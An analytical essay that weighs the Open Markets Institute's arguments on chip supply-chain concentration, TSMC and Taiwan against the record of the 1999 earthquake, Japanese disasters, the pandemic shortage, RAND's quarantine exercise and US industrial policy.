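# The Open Markets Institute on chip supply chains, TSMC and national security

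## How could a shock in Taiwan stop factories around the world?

The Open Markets Institute is a Washington research and advocacy group that campaigns against monopoly. Directed by Barry Lynn, a former business journalist, it began as a programme at New America, a think tank, and later became independent. Much of its recent work concerns Google, Amazon and Facebook, but its *Open Markets Primer on Economic Interdependence, Industrial Supply Chains, and Shocks* traces all of the institute's research on monopoly back to an earthquake in Taiwan on 21 September 1999.

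In *Unmade in America* (Harper's Magazine, June 2002), Lynn argued that entire industries had come to rely on single sources of supply, so one earthquake, attack or embargo could halt the US economy. He expanded the essay into a book, *End of the Line* (2005). He took the argument to Congress during the pandemic, telling a Senate subcommittee in *The Lessons of America's Supply Chain Crisis* (2021) that concentrated production had led to the shortages at the time.

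Lynn's (2012) first example in *Built to Break* depends on foundries, which make only chips that other companies have designed. Chipmakers traditionally designed their own chips and made them in their own factories, or fabs, where circuits are printed onto silicon discs called wafers. Foundries let "fabless" firms sell chips without owning a factory. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry, and its rival United Microelectronics (UMC) built very large fabs in Hsinchu, a city south of Taipei. Established chipmakers became customers too. Motorola signed a large agreement with TSMC in 1999 as part of a plan to outsource half its chipmaking, according to the consultancy Business Strategies International. By the late 1990s, Lynn writes, production of certain specialised chips was moving to Hsinchu from more than twenty firms around the world.

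### The earthquake of September 1999

The earthquake struck central Taiwan at 1:47 a.m., near the town of Chi-Chi, and killed more than 2,400 people. Lynn put its magnitude at 7.6 in 2002 and 2012 and at 7.3 in 2021. Both figures are right because they come from different scales, as Lee and Loh explain in *The Chi-Chi, Taiwan Earthquake of September 21, 1999* (2000). Their volume is the work of American and Taiwanese engineers who visited the island within weeks, and it provides an independent check on the rest of Lynn's account.

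Hsinchu's science park lay about 110 kilometres from the epicentre and housed 28 fabs, six of them TSMC's, by the count of Semiconductor Digest. Lynn wrote in 2012 that the quake had not damaged the foundries, and in 2021 that they had suffered minor damage, which is closer to the truth. Occupants of the park returned 171 damage forms to Lee and Loh's Taiwanese colleagues, reporting no damage on 101 of them and mostly light damage, such as cracked walls, on the rest. Inside the fabs, unbolted machines slid or toppled, and TSMC had to replace broken masks, the stencils for printing circuits.

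The loss of electricity stopped production. The quake wrecked switching stations and transmission lines near the epicentre and blacked out the whole island. TSMC (1999) reported that day that it had enough standby power to shut its equipment down in an orderly way, but not enough to run it. The company received a quarter of its usual supply on the third day and all of it on the fifth. Semiconductor Digest reports that wafer production was at 20 per cent of normal on the fifth day and 90 per cent on the eighth. TSMC (1999) was a little more cautious on 27 September, when it expected to reach 80 per cent of normal activity three days later. Lee and Loh judge that recovery was essentially complete within two weeks, after a stoppage in which Hsinchu and other industrial parks lost about ten days of production.

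Lynn also says that chips could not leave Taiwan for about a week because the airports had no power. But the Taipei Times (1999) reported the day after the quake that the major ports and air terminals were operating as normal. The power cut at the fabs is enough to explain a gap of about a week in deliveries, so his timing is plausible even if he is wrong about the airports.

His account of what happened abroad is harder to confirm. He told the Senate that computer plants in California, Texas and elsewhere began to shut within days, and the synopsis of *End of the Line* on AbeBooks names Dell and Hewlett-Packard as companies that closed assembly lines and sent workers home. Reporters at the time found late shipments and lost sales. Compaq, then the biggest PC maker, warned retailers of "spot delays" but expected no material effect on its results, according to CNNfn's *Compaq may delay PCs*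 (1999). *Chip woes worse?* (Moore, 1999) surveyed the industry sixteen days after the quake and reported no closed assembly lines. Hewlett-Packard expected sales growth at the low end of its range, and AMD had produced 350,000 motherboards for its new Athlon processor, about 150,000 fewer than it would normally expect. One industry expert told the Los Angeles Times, in *PC Makers Expected to Weather Quake Aftershocks* (1999), that the quake might take 5 per cent off the quarter's profits.

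Even these modest losses had more than one cause. The Taipei Times (1999) reported in November that TSMC and UMC had been turning customers away before the quake, and CircuiTree (1999) listed memory chips, capacitors and flat panels among the parts already in short supply. Dell said a shortage of notebook screens hurt it more than the earthquake did. Lee and Loh note that some analysts suspected computer makers of blaming Taiwan for unrelated shortfalls. In 2002 Lynn cited a 7 per cent fall in worldwide electronics orders in October 1999. Taiwan's exports grew by only 0.9 per cent year on year in September, compared with an average of 10.4 per cent in the previous three months, but growth recovered to 13.2 per cent in October.

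Lynn's description of the event has grown stronger over time. In 2002 he wrote that a catastrophic shutdown had been "barely avoided"; by 2012 he was calling the same week "the first true industrial crash". The earlier wording fits the evidence better. A power failure in one industrial park did disrupt computer makers on another continent within weeks, which is what Lynn needed to show, but it did not stop the industry.

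The shortage also hurt some companies more than others. Moore expected third-tier computer makers to run short first, because chip suppliers would look after their best customers, and Dell's finance chief said openly that this gave the company leverage. According to Tech Monitor, the main losers were small shops in Asian computer arcades. They assembled unbranded machines from parts bought at spot prices, while large manufacturers had long-term contracts.

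Lynn attributes the mild outcome to luck, arguing that a slightly stronger quake, or one a few miles nearer Hsinchu, could have paralyzed large parts of the economy for months. That was plausible in 1999. In 2021 he went further, saying the world was still just as vulnerable to an earthquake, but the engineering record contradicts this. According to Fortune (2024), TSMC has since anchored its equipment, fitted dampers that cut the shaking in its buildings by 15 to 20 per cent and installed an early warning system. After the strong earthquake of April 2024, the company briefly evacuated some fabs and found no damage to its critical tools, according to Michigan Public (2024). *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers*, in Tom's Hardware, estimates that a later quake of magnitude 6.4 may have spoiled work on up to 20,000 wafers. The plants again escaped serious damage, though these protections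 would not help in a blockade or a war.

### Three conditions for an industrial crash

Lynn uses "industrial crash" to mean a chain of factory shutdowns that spreads across companies and countries after one source of supply is lost. *Built to Break* gives three conditions for such a crash: a large share of the capacity to make a "keystone" component, a part that many products need, is in one region or even one plant; a natural or political disaster cuts that place off; and buyers have no ready substitute.

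The first condition concerns particular parts, so a country's overall share of an industry can hide it. In 1999 Taiwan made only about a tenth of the world's chips by value, according to an estimate quoted in Computerworld, but the bank Merrill Lynch warned that some segments were far more exposed than others. The first shortage one analyst feared after the earthquake was in graphics chipsets. The third condition holds for foundry chips because each design is custom work. Byrne (2024), in *Risk in the Electronics Supply Chain from Soup to Nuts*, points out that contract manufacturers commit to such orders well in advance and that changing the mix of output is slow and costly. A customer who loses one fab therefore cannot simply send the same design to another.

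Lynn gives two reasons why companies let themselves become so exposed. The first is that they often do not know they are. He wrote in 2002 that Dell's executives knew almost nothing of their dependence on TSMC until shipments stopped, because Dell's suppliers bought the chips. The second is that a company does not fall behind its competitors if a disruption stops them all. Lynn cites an American executive whom the Financial Times asked what a disaster would do in Guangdong, the Chinese province where one of his company's two main factories stood. The executive said that production would stop, but so would that of every competitor. A second source therefore costs a single firm money and gives it little advantage, even if all the firms together would be better off with one.

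Open Markets has stretched the definition over the years. Its *How to fix supply chains?* lists seven crashes between 1999 and 2020 and attributes all three conditions to each. The 2000 fire at a chip plant in New Mexico fits the definition well. By the institute's account, the fire left Ericsson so short of parts that it quit the handset business. The collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008 does not fit, because demand fell and no disaster cut off a keystone plant. The border closures after the attacks of 11 September 2001 do not fit either, because they did not depend on one component or one region.

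Production of at least one chip material was dangerously concentrated earlier than Lynn's 2012 account allows. He wrote then that large-scale crashes could not have happened until well into the 1990s, because every important part had many sources. But he had used an example from July 1993 at the launch of *End of the Line*, summarised in the Wilson Center's *Book Launch -- End of the Line* (2005). An explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan, destroyed half the world's capacity for a resin used in chip casings. Memory prices doubled and the cost of a personal computer rose by $100.

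### Two pairs of disasters in Japan

To show that something had changed, Lynn tries to compare similar cases. Both pairs of cases come from Japan, and the figures are his own.

In February 1997 a fire at the Aisin Seiki plant in Kariya destroyed the machines that made a brake valve for Toyota. Toyota had no other source and almost no stock, so it closed its main production complex within hours. The valve took more than a week to return to full production, and by then Toyota was about 70,000 vehicles behind plan. Toyota made up the loss through overtime and kept its purchasing system because it decided the savings outweighed the risk. Nissan, Honda and Mazda kept producing throughout because Japanese carmakers generally refused to share suppliers in those years.

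Ten years later, in July 2007, a magnitude 6.6 earthquake off Niigata shut down Riken, a small company that made piston rings costing about $3 each. Toyota again closed within hours, as did eleven other car and truck makers, because all twelve relied on the same small complex of factories.

The second, larger pair is the Kobe earthquake of 1995 and the Tohoku earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. Kobe hit Japan's industrial heart, and national production fell by 3 per cent in the following month, with minimal effects abroad. Tohoku hit a much less industrial region, but national output fell by 15.3 per cent, and by 13.5 per cent outside the disaster zone. World car production dropped by about 30 per cent for more than three months, and Goldman Sachs estimated that the disruption took a percentage point off annualised US growth in the second quarter. Lynn traces much of this to one factory.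 From 2003, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric and NEC had merged their production of automotive microcontrollers, the small chips that run a car's functions, into a single facility under a company named Renesas, which supplied plants around the world.

The Aisin and Riken cases make the better pair, since the trigger in each was the loss of one cheap part. They show that the more companies rely on a plant, whether one or twelve, the more have to stop when it shuts down. They cannot show that shared suppliers became more common between 1997 and 2007, because Lynn picked one part from each year and gives no figures for how many carmakers already bought Riken's rings in 1997. They are even weaker evidence that a change in competition law, his preferred explanation, caused such an increase.

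The Kobe and Tohoku earthquakes differed in too many ways for a comparison to show how much of the 15.3 per cent was due to a chokepoint. The 2011 Tohoku earthquake was far stronger, and it also caused a tsunami and the nuclear accident at Fukushima. These left much of eastern Japan short of electricity, which alone would have cut production well away from the coast. The Renesas factory is still good evidence that a chokepoint transmitted some of the damage.

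### Concentration or just-in-time delivery?

Lynn attributes the spread of supply shocks to the concentration of suppliers. Many commentators after Tohoku instead blamed just-in-time production, in which parts arrive only as the assembly line needs them. But Toyota was already the world's leading practitioner of just-in-time in 1997, he argues, and the damage from the Aisin fire did not spread beyond Toyota. By 2007 inventories were no leaner but suppliers were more concentrated, and the damage that year did spread. The Open Markets primer also concludes that just-in-time is "not the problem", though it can accelerate a shock.

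Lynn's own evidence supports a more mixed conclusion. A footnote in *Built to Break* mentions that many American assembly plants also depended on Riken's factories in 2007, but the rings crossed the Pacific by ship, so two to three weeks' supply was always at sea. Among the factories that relied on the lost plant, those with stock in transit kept running while the others stopped. His Harper's essay reported that computer makers commonly held 60 or even 120 days of inventory around 1997, and that Dell had cut its own to four days by 2001, when it overtook Compaq. A company with two months of chips in stock would hardly have been affected by a one-week gap in deliveries from Hsinchu. In 2005 he still counted global just-in-time among the causes of fragility.

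*Financial performance of supply chains after disruptions* examined the share prices of four large computer makers after the 1999 earthquake and the rise in memory prices that followed. Investors seem to have expected lower profits from the "pull" model, in which a company builds to order and holds little stock. The Register reached the same conclusion about Dell in *Quake ripples and Rambus fiasco hit Dell, HP* (1999).

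The loss of a plant can affect more companies when production is concentrated, and larger inventories give those companies more time before they run short. In an outage of a week or two, like that of 1999, stockpiles could prevent most of the disruption. If an earthquake or a war destroyed the fabs, no realistic stockpile would last until they were rebuilt, and Lynn would be right to emphasize concentration.

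### The chip shortage of 2020–2022

The pandemic shortage was a different test of the argument, because no single disaster cut Taiwan's fabs off from their customers. Lynn blamed TSMC, telling the Senate in December 2021 that the company had failed to invest enough to meet demand and was increasingly tempted to exploit its chokepoint for profit. The losses he listed were real. Ford lost about half its planned production in the second quarter of 2021. In the third quarter, Toyota's output fell nearly 40 per cent below the year before, and Volkswagen's was 30 per cent below projections.

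The claim about deliberate underinvestment is separate from the one about earthquakes. An earthquake exposes the risk of having production in only a few places. Deliberate underinvestment would be an abuse of power by the few owners who control production, and the output lost by three carmakers does not establish that this happened.

TSMC's spending only partly supports the charge. Its capital expenditure roughly tripled between 2018 and 2021, from about $10 billion to about $30 billion a year. Fabs take years to build, so the 2021 spending, the largest of those years, came too late to help carmakers that year. Most of the money also went into leading-edge chips, while cars mainly use older types. A critic could fairly say that TSMC neglected the older processes, but carmakers had given it little reason to expand them. They cut their chip orders in the spring of 2020, when car sales collapsed,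 and by the time they wanted the chips back, makers of computers and other electronics had taken the capacity. To support the monopoly explanation, Lynn would need to show that foundries without TSMC's market power had built more spare capacity, and his testimony includes no such comparison.

The economist Paul Krugman attributed the wider supply crisis to a shift in demand, as people who were afraid to go out bought goods instead of services, and he expected the problem to ease soon. Lynn, who quotes him, concedes "some truth" in this but calls the idea that the crisis would sort itself out "embarrassingly naïve", arguing that monopolists had stripped out all the slack.

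Byrne, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, describes simultaneous shocks to demand and supply. Demand shifted towards durable goods, especially electronics. Lockdowns and illness reduced the workforce in chip testing and product assembly, the loss of passenger flights reduced air cargo space, and drought in Taiwan, winter storms in Texas and fires in Japan disrupted supply further. Supply could not respond quickly because chips lose value fast, so companies keep plants busy and inventories low, and because a new plant costs between $10 billion and $30 billion. These constraints would apply to any owner, so they explain the lack of spare capacity without a monopolist, though they do not rule one out. The extra capacity, about a fifth of the world total, began to come on line only in 2023, and slowly, so Krugman's "soon" looks optimistic.

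## Does dependence on Taiwan's chips threaten national security?

Most of the shocks in Lynn's early examples were accidents, but he has warned for two decades that a hostile government could cut off supplies on purpose. In *A Political Economics of Security, Stability, and Peace*, Lynn (2024) listed eight threats for a Senate subcommittee and traced them all to the extreme concentration of production. Three bear directly on national security: production systems could collapse, rivals could coerce the United States by threatening to withhold vital goods, and the country could fail to make weapons in time and at a reasonable cost. Lynn treats these as one problem, but they involve different countries, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

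### Three separate dangers

A disaster or a war could halt production in Taiwan. New plants in other countries would reduce the damage, whatever the cause or motive.

Coercion works through a threat, so it can succeed even if trade never stops. China could threaten to withhold Chinese goods from a country that needs them unless that country changed a policy. It could do the same with Taiwanese goods if it gained control of the island's trade. Either way, the outcome would depend on which side could bear the loss of trade for longer.

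When weapons makers rely on a single supplier, a fire or a bankruptcy could be enough to cause a dangerous shortage, even without a foreign enemy. Lynn quotes a Pentagon report that called the number of cases with only one supplier "staggering" and found them typically three to seven levels down the supply chain. Some of these chains lead to China. *Chained to China* (2025), a chapter of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report to Congress, says one data firm found Chinese critical minerals in 78 per cent of the components of American weapons systems. Taiwan's fabs matter to weapons makers mainly for the most advanced military electronics.

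Lynn argued in 2024 that China need not invade or even blockade Taiwan, because closing its own borders would disrupt the supply of essential goods in almost every country. This supports the coercion argument only for goods from China. The fabs in Hsinchu would keep running, but many of their chips would not reach customers as finished products, because China leads the world in packaging, testing and final assembly. A new fab in Arizona would not solve that problem. If Lynn is right about the borders, Taiwan is not the most important chokepoint in his argument.

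A complete closure would also cost China its export income. The USCC observes that Beijing has mostly chosen targets where its own losses are small. Lynn expected something similar in *War, Trade and Utopia*, a 2005 essay in The National Interest, where he feared "carefully calibrated coercion" more than a total break in trade. That earlier scenario is more plausible than a complete closure.

### The argument that shared supply chains prevent war

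Lynn's 2005 essay opposes a more optimistic view of the same facts, whose best-known advocate is the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman. *The Dell Theory of Conflict Prevention* (Friedman, 2007) argues that two countries in the same major supply chain will never fight each other while both remain in it. Friedman reasoned that a government that started a war would lose its country's place in the chain, and that customers who had found other suppliers might not return for a long time. He compared the loss to an oil producer's wells running dry.

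Friedman called China and Taiwan the theory's most important test. He saw early support in Taiwan's December 2004 election, when voters denied a parliamentary majority to the party that favoured independence. He also cited the 2002 crisis between India and Pakistan. After the US government urged Americans to leave India, a large American client told the outsourcing company Wipro that it was looking for alternatives. Indian technology firms then pressed their government to keep the country stable, and the government stepped back from the confrontation.

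Neither case isolates the effect of supply chains. Taiwanese voters who feared only an invasion would have voted the same way, and Friedman concedes that Pakistan's nuclear weapons also restrained India. He also writes that the theory "does not make wars obsolete" and guarantees only that governments will think harder before starting one and lose far more if they do.

Friedman named the theory after the maker of his laptop, and Dell's list of parts for that machine is useful evidence for Lynn's argument. Dell had several suppliers for most of the thirty key components, so it did not depend on a single company for each of those parts, but the suppliers' factories were often close together. Both possible sources of the graphics card were factories in China, and every possible motherboard came from Shanghai or Taiwan.

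The "silicon shield" applies similar reasoning to Taiwan alone. Craig Addison, a former editor of an electronics magazine, used the phrase in a newspaper essay in September 2000, a year after the earthquake. He argued that a Chinese attack would cut off much of the world's supply of computer hardware and wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies in the United States, Japan and Europe. China might hold back because it fears its own losses or because it expects the United States to fight to protect its supply. Friedman's theory depends only on the fear of loss, but much of the current debate is about American intervention.

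In *An Insurance Policy for Dependence of US Supply Chains on Foreign Providers*, a 2023 chapter for the Hoover Institution, Ford doubts that chips will strongly influence Beijing's decision on whether to use force. He argues that China's interest in Taiwan rests on broader political and strategic aims. If he is right, chips do little to protect Taiwan or to give China an extra reason to attack.

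### Does dependence tempt the stronger side?

Lynn replies to Friedman that not everyone who can disrupt a shared system wants to keep it running. His examples in 2005 were a faction in Beijing that wants to bring down its own government, and Taiwanese who might threaten the chip supply to win independence. His main point is that even a perfectly rational government may decide to cause a break in trade if it believes that its rival would suffer more. He therefore rejected a comparison by Andrew Grove, then chairman of Intel, who had said that a conflict over Taiwan would bring the computing equivalent of mutually assured destruction. Lynn wrote that nobody was managing this balance the way the nuclear powers had actively managed their balance of terror.

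Lynn has drawn on several historical cases to support the argument. In 2012 he cited the Suez crisis of 1956. By his account, the Eisenhower administration forced Britain, France and Israel to reverse their invasion of Egypt by threatening to crash the pound and cut off oil to Western Europe. Of his cases, this is the least like Taiwan, because the United States was putting pressure on its own allies and the dependent countries were the ones that had invaded. Dependence also helped to end a war, which is closer to Friedman's prediction than to Lynn's.

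China's rare-earth embargo of 2010 is much closer. Rare earths go into magnets, lasers and electronics, and Japan bought more than 90 per cent of its imports from China. After a Chinese fishing boat and a Japanese coast guard ship collided near disputed islands, China suspended exports to Japan, although it never officially announced a ban. Japan quickly gave in and released the boat's captain. It then spent 100 billion yen on mines elsewhere, stockpiles and substitutes, but in 2025 it still depended on China for about 60 per cent of its imports, according to the USCC.

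The embargo also had a weakness that Lynn does not mention. Beijing did not fully control the more than 100 companies that produced rare earths in China, and smugglers got round the restrictions. It cut the number of producers to six by 2016 and later merged them into a single group. In April 2025 it required export licences for seven rare earths in retaliation for American tariffs, and the USCC concludes that fear of further escalation limited the US response. This episode is the best evidence for Lynn's warning about coercion, but it concerns goods made in China rather than Taiwan.

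Lynn's most recent case is Germany's reliance on Russian gas and oil, which he says Vladimir Putin exploited. The parallel with Taiwan is indirect, because Russia did not attack Germany. But an aggressor may expect less resistance from countries that need its exports, and China could expect the same of America's allies. Lynn offers no evidence, however, that German dependence influenced Putin's decision to invade Ukraine, and Germany supported Ukraine anyway.

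In the Suez, rare-earth and gas cases, the government applying the pressure already controlled what it threatened to withhold. China does not control TSMC's chips, so to use them as leverage it would have to blockade Taiwan, occupy it or frighten it into submission, each of which would risk war. The cases therefore support Lynn's claim about China's own exports much better than they support a claim about Taiwan's fabs.

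In 2005, Lynn called the outbreak of war in 1914 by far the most important example. He wrote that Germany went to war knowing that Britain had outsourced its shell-grade steel to German mills. British armies ran short of artillery shells until the United States agreed to supply steel. The example shows that trade did not prevent a war, but Lynn does not show that Britain's dependence on German steel made Germany more willing to fight.

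Historical research suggests a different danger, that the dependent country may attack first. In *Economic Interdependence and War*, the political scientist Dale Copeland found that interdependence played a moderate to strong causal role in 30 of 40 historical periods, according to a review in Responsible Statecraft. Its effect depended on whether leaders expected trade to continue. Japan, which depended on American trade, attacked the United States in 1941 after an American embargo. For Taiwan, this means that China's expectations matter as much as its leverage. American controls on chip exports since October 2022 have given Beijing less reason to count on future supplies, and so less to lose from a war.

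### RAND's exercise on a Chinese quarantine

In *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, Martin, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) at RAND, an American research organisation, examined what could happen if China gained control of Taiwan's trade. They ran a tabletop exercise, a structured discussion of an imagined crisis. The players came from the US executive branch, Congress and industries that use chips. They worked in three separate teams and then met to compare their decisions. RAND's staff scripted the actions of China, Taiwan and the rest of the world.

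The crisis begins in 2025, when China demands unification and sends forces to inspect all cargo entering and leaving Taiwan. It lets most trade continue but forbids exports of high-end chips to the United States. The exercise then follows two paths.

In the peaceful version, Taiwan gives in after a year and China takes over the fabs intact, raising China's share of the world's high-end processor output from 2 to 43 per cent. The government players wanted strong, immediate action, such as protecting American designs. The industry players saw ill-considered government restrictions as the greater threat and wanted to keep buying from the same factories. Martin and colleagues judged that none of the proposed measures would have reduced American dependence in the near term.

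In the contested version, Taiwan refuses to unify but tries to placate China by halting high-end exports to every country. China responds by cutting off nearly all of the island's fuel imports, and chip production stops for lack of energy, as it did after the 1999 earthquake. Taiwan threatens to destroy the fabs if China invades. The players could abandon Taiwan to get the chips back, or support it and accept a probable depression. This time, government and industry agreed that the state should ration the remaining supply. Replacing Taiwan's capacity would take two to five years, even on optimistic assumptions about equipment, permits and workers.

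Martin and colleagues report that the United States never gained an advantage in either version of the exercise, and that most players had not known how long new capacity would take to build. The surprise of well-placed officials is informative because people are unlikely to prepare for a dependence they do not know about. The bleak choices are weaker evidence because the designers had ruled out a military response from the start. No team played China, so the exercise could not test the central claim of the silicon shield, that Beijing would hold back for fear of its own losses. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that every major economy would suffer and that they had not worked out how quickly China could replace what it lost.

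### Would moving production abroad leave Taiwan less safe?

The RAND report used 2021 data, in which Taiwan made 41 per cent of the world's processors below 22 nanometres and 92 per cent of those below 10. The nanometre figure is a label for each generation of manufacturing process, and smaller means newer. *Silicon Triangle Introduction* (Schell, Diamond and Ellis, 2023) put TSMC's share of leading-edge chips at more than 90 per cent. These figures predate production at TSMC's first Arizona fab, and a 10-nanometre threshold now includes several older generations. They therefore don't show Taiwan's exact share in late 2026, but the dependence has clearly not ended. In *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*, Fan (2026) reported that David Feith, a former White House official, called Taiwan's role in the AI supply chain irreplaceable for the foreseeable future and warned Taiwan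 against spending too little on defence.

In 2005 Lynn proposed that at least 75 per cent of the capacity on which the United States relies should be beyond the reach of Chinese authorities "or Chinese arms", which would rule out Taiwan's dominance as well as China's. The silicon shield theory implies that this shift would endanger Taiwan, because the United States would lose less if the island fell. Martin and colleagues disagree, arguing that with other sources of chips, the United States and its allies could support Taiwan without risking their own economies.

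Which of them is right depends on why the United States would defend Taiwan. Spreading chip production weakens the commitment if chips are the main reason for it, but makes the commitment easier to keep if the reasons are strategic or democratic, as Ford thinks they should be.

TSMC's growing investment in the United States has stirred debate over this question. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, accepts that American fabs should in theory reduce dependence. But he fears that the investment will work like "a large bribe", strengthening Taiwan's silicon shield by giving the United States a bigger stake in TSMC and drawing it into a war over Taiwan. His argument is about political influence, so it could hold even if the new fabs made the United States less dependent on chips made in Taiwan.

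Taiwan's government presents expansion abroad as good for its security. President Lai Ching-te said in September that the industry's foreign ties were making the supply chain more diversified and resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's chips link global partners, strengthen supply chain* (2026). Taiwan has also signalled that it will share the benefits of its chip industry with like-minded partners, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026). President Trump has repeatedly said that Taiwan "stole" the American chip industry. In November the foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, rejected the charge that Taiwan had weakened that industry and called Taiwan an "indispensable" partner in America's AI ambitions, Voice of America (2026) reported.

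These messages conflict somewhat, since a fully diversified supply chain would have no indispensable member. They are compatible only if Taiwan keeps the work that others cannot yet do. Premier Cho Jung-tai expects the island to remain at the centre of the industry's growth, according to Focus Taiwan's *Premier highlights Taiwan's key role in global AI development* (2026). That would preserve Taiwan's importance to Washington but also leave the United States exposed to the stoppage that Lynn fears.

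## What moved chipmaking to Taiwan, and can industrial policy spread it out?

In *Built to Break*, Lynn blames "bad law", not technology or market forces, for putting so much of the world's chipmaking in one place. He argues that American governments dropped the antitrust, trade and corporate rules that had kept production spread out, and that new rules could spread it out again.

### The antitrust turn of 1981

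For most of the twentieth century, US antitrust officials tried to keep at least four companies competing to make any important product, a practice that Lynn calls the "Rule of Four". In 1981 the Reagan administration replaced it with a "consumer welfare" test, which let companies consolidate, sometimes to the point of monopoly, if they could argue that greater efficiency would lower prices. In *America's BREAK and TAKE Economic System*, Lynn (2022) asked Congress to restore fixed limits on concentration and end the use of economic models in enforcement.

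This change is only loosely linked to Taiwan. TSMC did not grow out of a merger that American officials could have blocked. According to *How Intel Financialized and Lost Leadership in Semiconductor Fabrication*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), Morris Chang, an engineer who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, launched TSMC in 1987 with money from a Taiwanese state fund and the Dutch company Philips. Chang saw an opportunity in making chips for fabless firms, which had been multiplying since the early 1980s. Antitrust law has rarely stopped a company from buying a part instead of making it, and the older policy sometimes encouraged outsourcing. By Lynn's own account, IBM opened its personal computer to outside suppliers in 1981 partly because it was fighting an antitrust suit.

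Open Markets has better evidence in the case of AMD, Intel's last American rival in PC processors. Garphil Julien, a researcher at the institute, wrote in the Washington Monthly (2021) that Intel used illegal tactics, such as subsidising the advertising of PC makers that bought its chips. AMD became so weak that it gave up its factories, and the United States lost a possible second source of advanced processors. But if the tactics were already illegal, the problem was poor enforcement, and a new legal standard might not have saved AMD.

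A Rule of Four would also be hard to apply now, because only TSMC, Samsung and Intel are serious contenders at the leading edge and a limit on mergers cannot create a fourth.

### Trade rules and the memory-chip precedent

Lynn also blames the Uruguay Round trade agreement of 1994 and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which began work the following year. He argues that they left foreign governments free to capture whole industries, and that Taiwan's government used this freedom to build enormous foundries with TSMC and UMC.

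The dates do not fit the WTO explanation well. Taiwan had founded both companies by 1987 but joined the WTO only in 2002, more than two years after the earthquake showed how much production had moved to Hsinchu. WTO rules therefore did not prevent Washington from restricting Taiwanese chips in the 1990s. Lynn is more convincing when he says that the United States had lost interest in policing where its supplies came from.

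Lynn's model of good policy is the American response to Japan in the 1980s. In 1978, US companies held 70 per cent of the world market for DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers. Their share then fell to 20 per cent, while Japan's reached 75 per cent in 1986. Over the next two years the Reagan administration imposed quotas and tariffs and funded Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers. It did not press computer makers such as Hewlett-Packard to buy American. He concludes that the aim was to limit how much of the industry any one country could hold. Some production returned to the United States, and much of the rest moved from Japan to South Korea, Taiwan and Germany.

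Phenomenal World (2023) offers a less generous reading, that American policymakers were trying to secure US dominance. The two readings support different policies today, since a cap on any country's share would favour new fabs in Japan or Germany as much as in Arizona.

The dispersal did not last. Lynn reported in 2012 that about 60 per cent of the world's DRAM capacity was in South Korea, mainly in and around Seoul. The policy had also encouraged American importers to buy from Taiwan. Lynn could reply that concentration returned because Washington stopped enforcing limits, but that would mean a single round of tariffs and subsidies is not enough. Dispersing production was also easier in the 1980s because DRAM was a standard product that companies in several countries could make. A foundry customer today has a custom design that very few foundries can manufacture.

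The Open Markets Institute would regulate buyers to keep supplies spread out. Its *Open Markets Files Comment Letter with Department of Commerce*, a response to a September 2021 government request, proposes requiring companies that import computer and communications hardware to diversify their contract manufacturing, map their suppliers and test how well the network would withstand a shock. Julien suggested a similar rule requiring anyone who sells essential finished goods in the United States to document "multiple, geographically diverse suppliers".

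Such a sourcing rule could cover chips inside finished goods as well as chips imported on their own. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, explains that most tariffs apply to the product that crosses the border. Customs officers treat an iPhone from China as a phone and ignore the chips inside it. Importers could therefore avoid a tariff on chips alone by buying the same chips inside finished goods.

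The Open Markets Institute also supports tariffs. In *Open Markets Submits a Comment Letter*, it told the US Trade Representative that the country had long used them "to target dangerous offshore chokepoints". The Trump administration has since put a 25 per cent tariff on certain semiconductors, with some exemptions, according to the legal site LexBlog. It also considered requiring chipmakers to match every imported chip with one made in the United States or pay a much higher tariff, according to Tom's Hardware's *New U.S. gov't rule says chipmakers have to make one chip*. Nobody had settled how to count a simple chip against a complex one. That plan would bring production to the United States, whereas the Open Markets rule would accept a second supplier in any safe country.

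### Intel's payouts to shareholders

Open Markets also blames the power that shareholders gained over American companies. Julien traces that power to a 1982 rule that protected companies from charges of share-price manipulation when they bought back their own stock, and to the spread of stock options as executive pay. The options let executives profit from a higher share price, and buybacks tend to raise the price by leaving fewer shares.

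Intel is Julien's main example. It spent $48.3 billion on buybacks from 2001 to 2010, then $58 billion on buybacks and dividends from 2011 to 2015 and another $72 billion from 2016 to 2020. The total is $178.3 billion, excluding dividends from the first decade. Julien argues that Intel should have spent the money on new foundries and mobile phone chips, and that TSMC and Samsung overtook it because they reinvested their profits.

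INET uses the same figures for 2011 to 2020 and is just as critical of buybacks, but concludes that they did not limit Intel's spending on chipmaking. Intel also invested $117 billion in plants and equipment and $119 billion in research over those ten years. It could afford this on top of the buybacks because it had other sources of cash, including $45 billion in long-term debt. From 2018 to 2020 it spent an average of $15.2 billion a year on plants, not far below TSMC's $17.2 billion in 2020. TSMC paid out half its net income in dividends over the decade, a larger share than Intel did.

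According to INET, Intel lacked the ability to turn investment into a working process. Its 10-nanometre production had been stuck at low volumes since 2018. INET still holds shareholder control partly responsible, because executives who judged success by the share price had less incentive, and eventually less ability, to manage difficult engineering. This explanation is more plausible than the claim that buybacks left the fabs short of money, but harder to prove. It also weakens the case for the simplest remedy, a ban on buybacks, which would leave Intel with more cash but not make it better at producing chips.

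### Cost, scale and TSMC's lead

The cost of leading-edge fabs could instead explain the shift to Taiwan, without any change in American law. Few companies can sell enough chips to pay for such fabs. A foundry can combine orders from many designers, while a company such as Intel has traditionally had to fill its fabs with its own products. Fortune (2025) reported that Intel's design business no longer earned enough to keep rebuilding its plants. TSMC's capital spending could reach $64 billion in 2026 alone, according to *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026).

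Larger chipmakers also gain more experience. Samsung made the chips for Apple's first iPhones but became Apple's main competitor in smartphones, so Apple turned to TSMC, which sells no phones. Moving all iPhone chip production to TSMC took more than five years. By 2020 Apple supplied a quarter of TSMC's revenue, and its orders helped TSMC pull ahead in each new manufacturing process.

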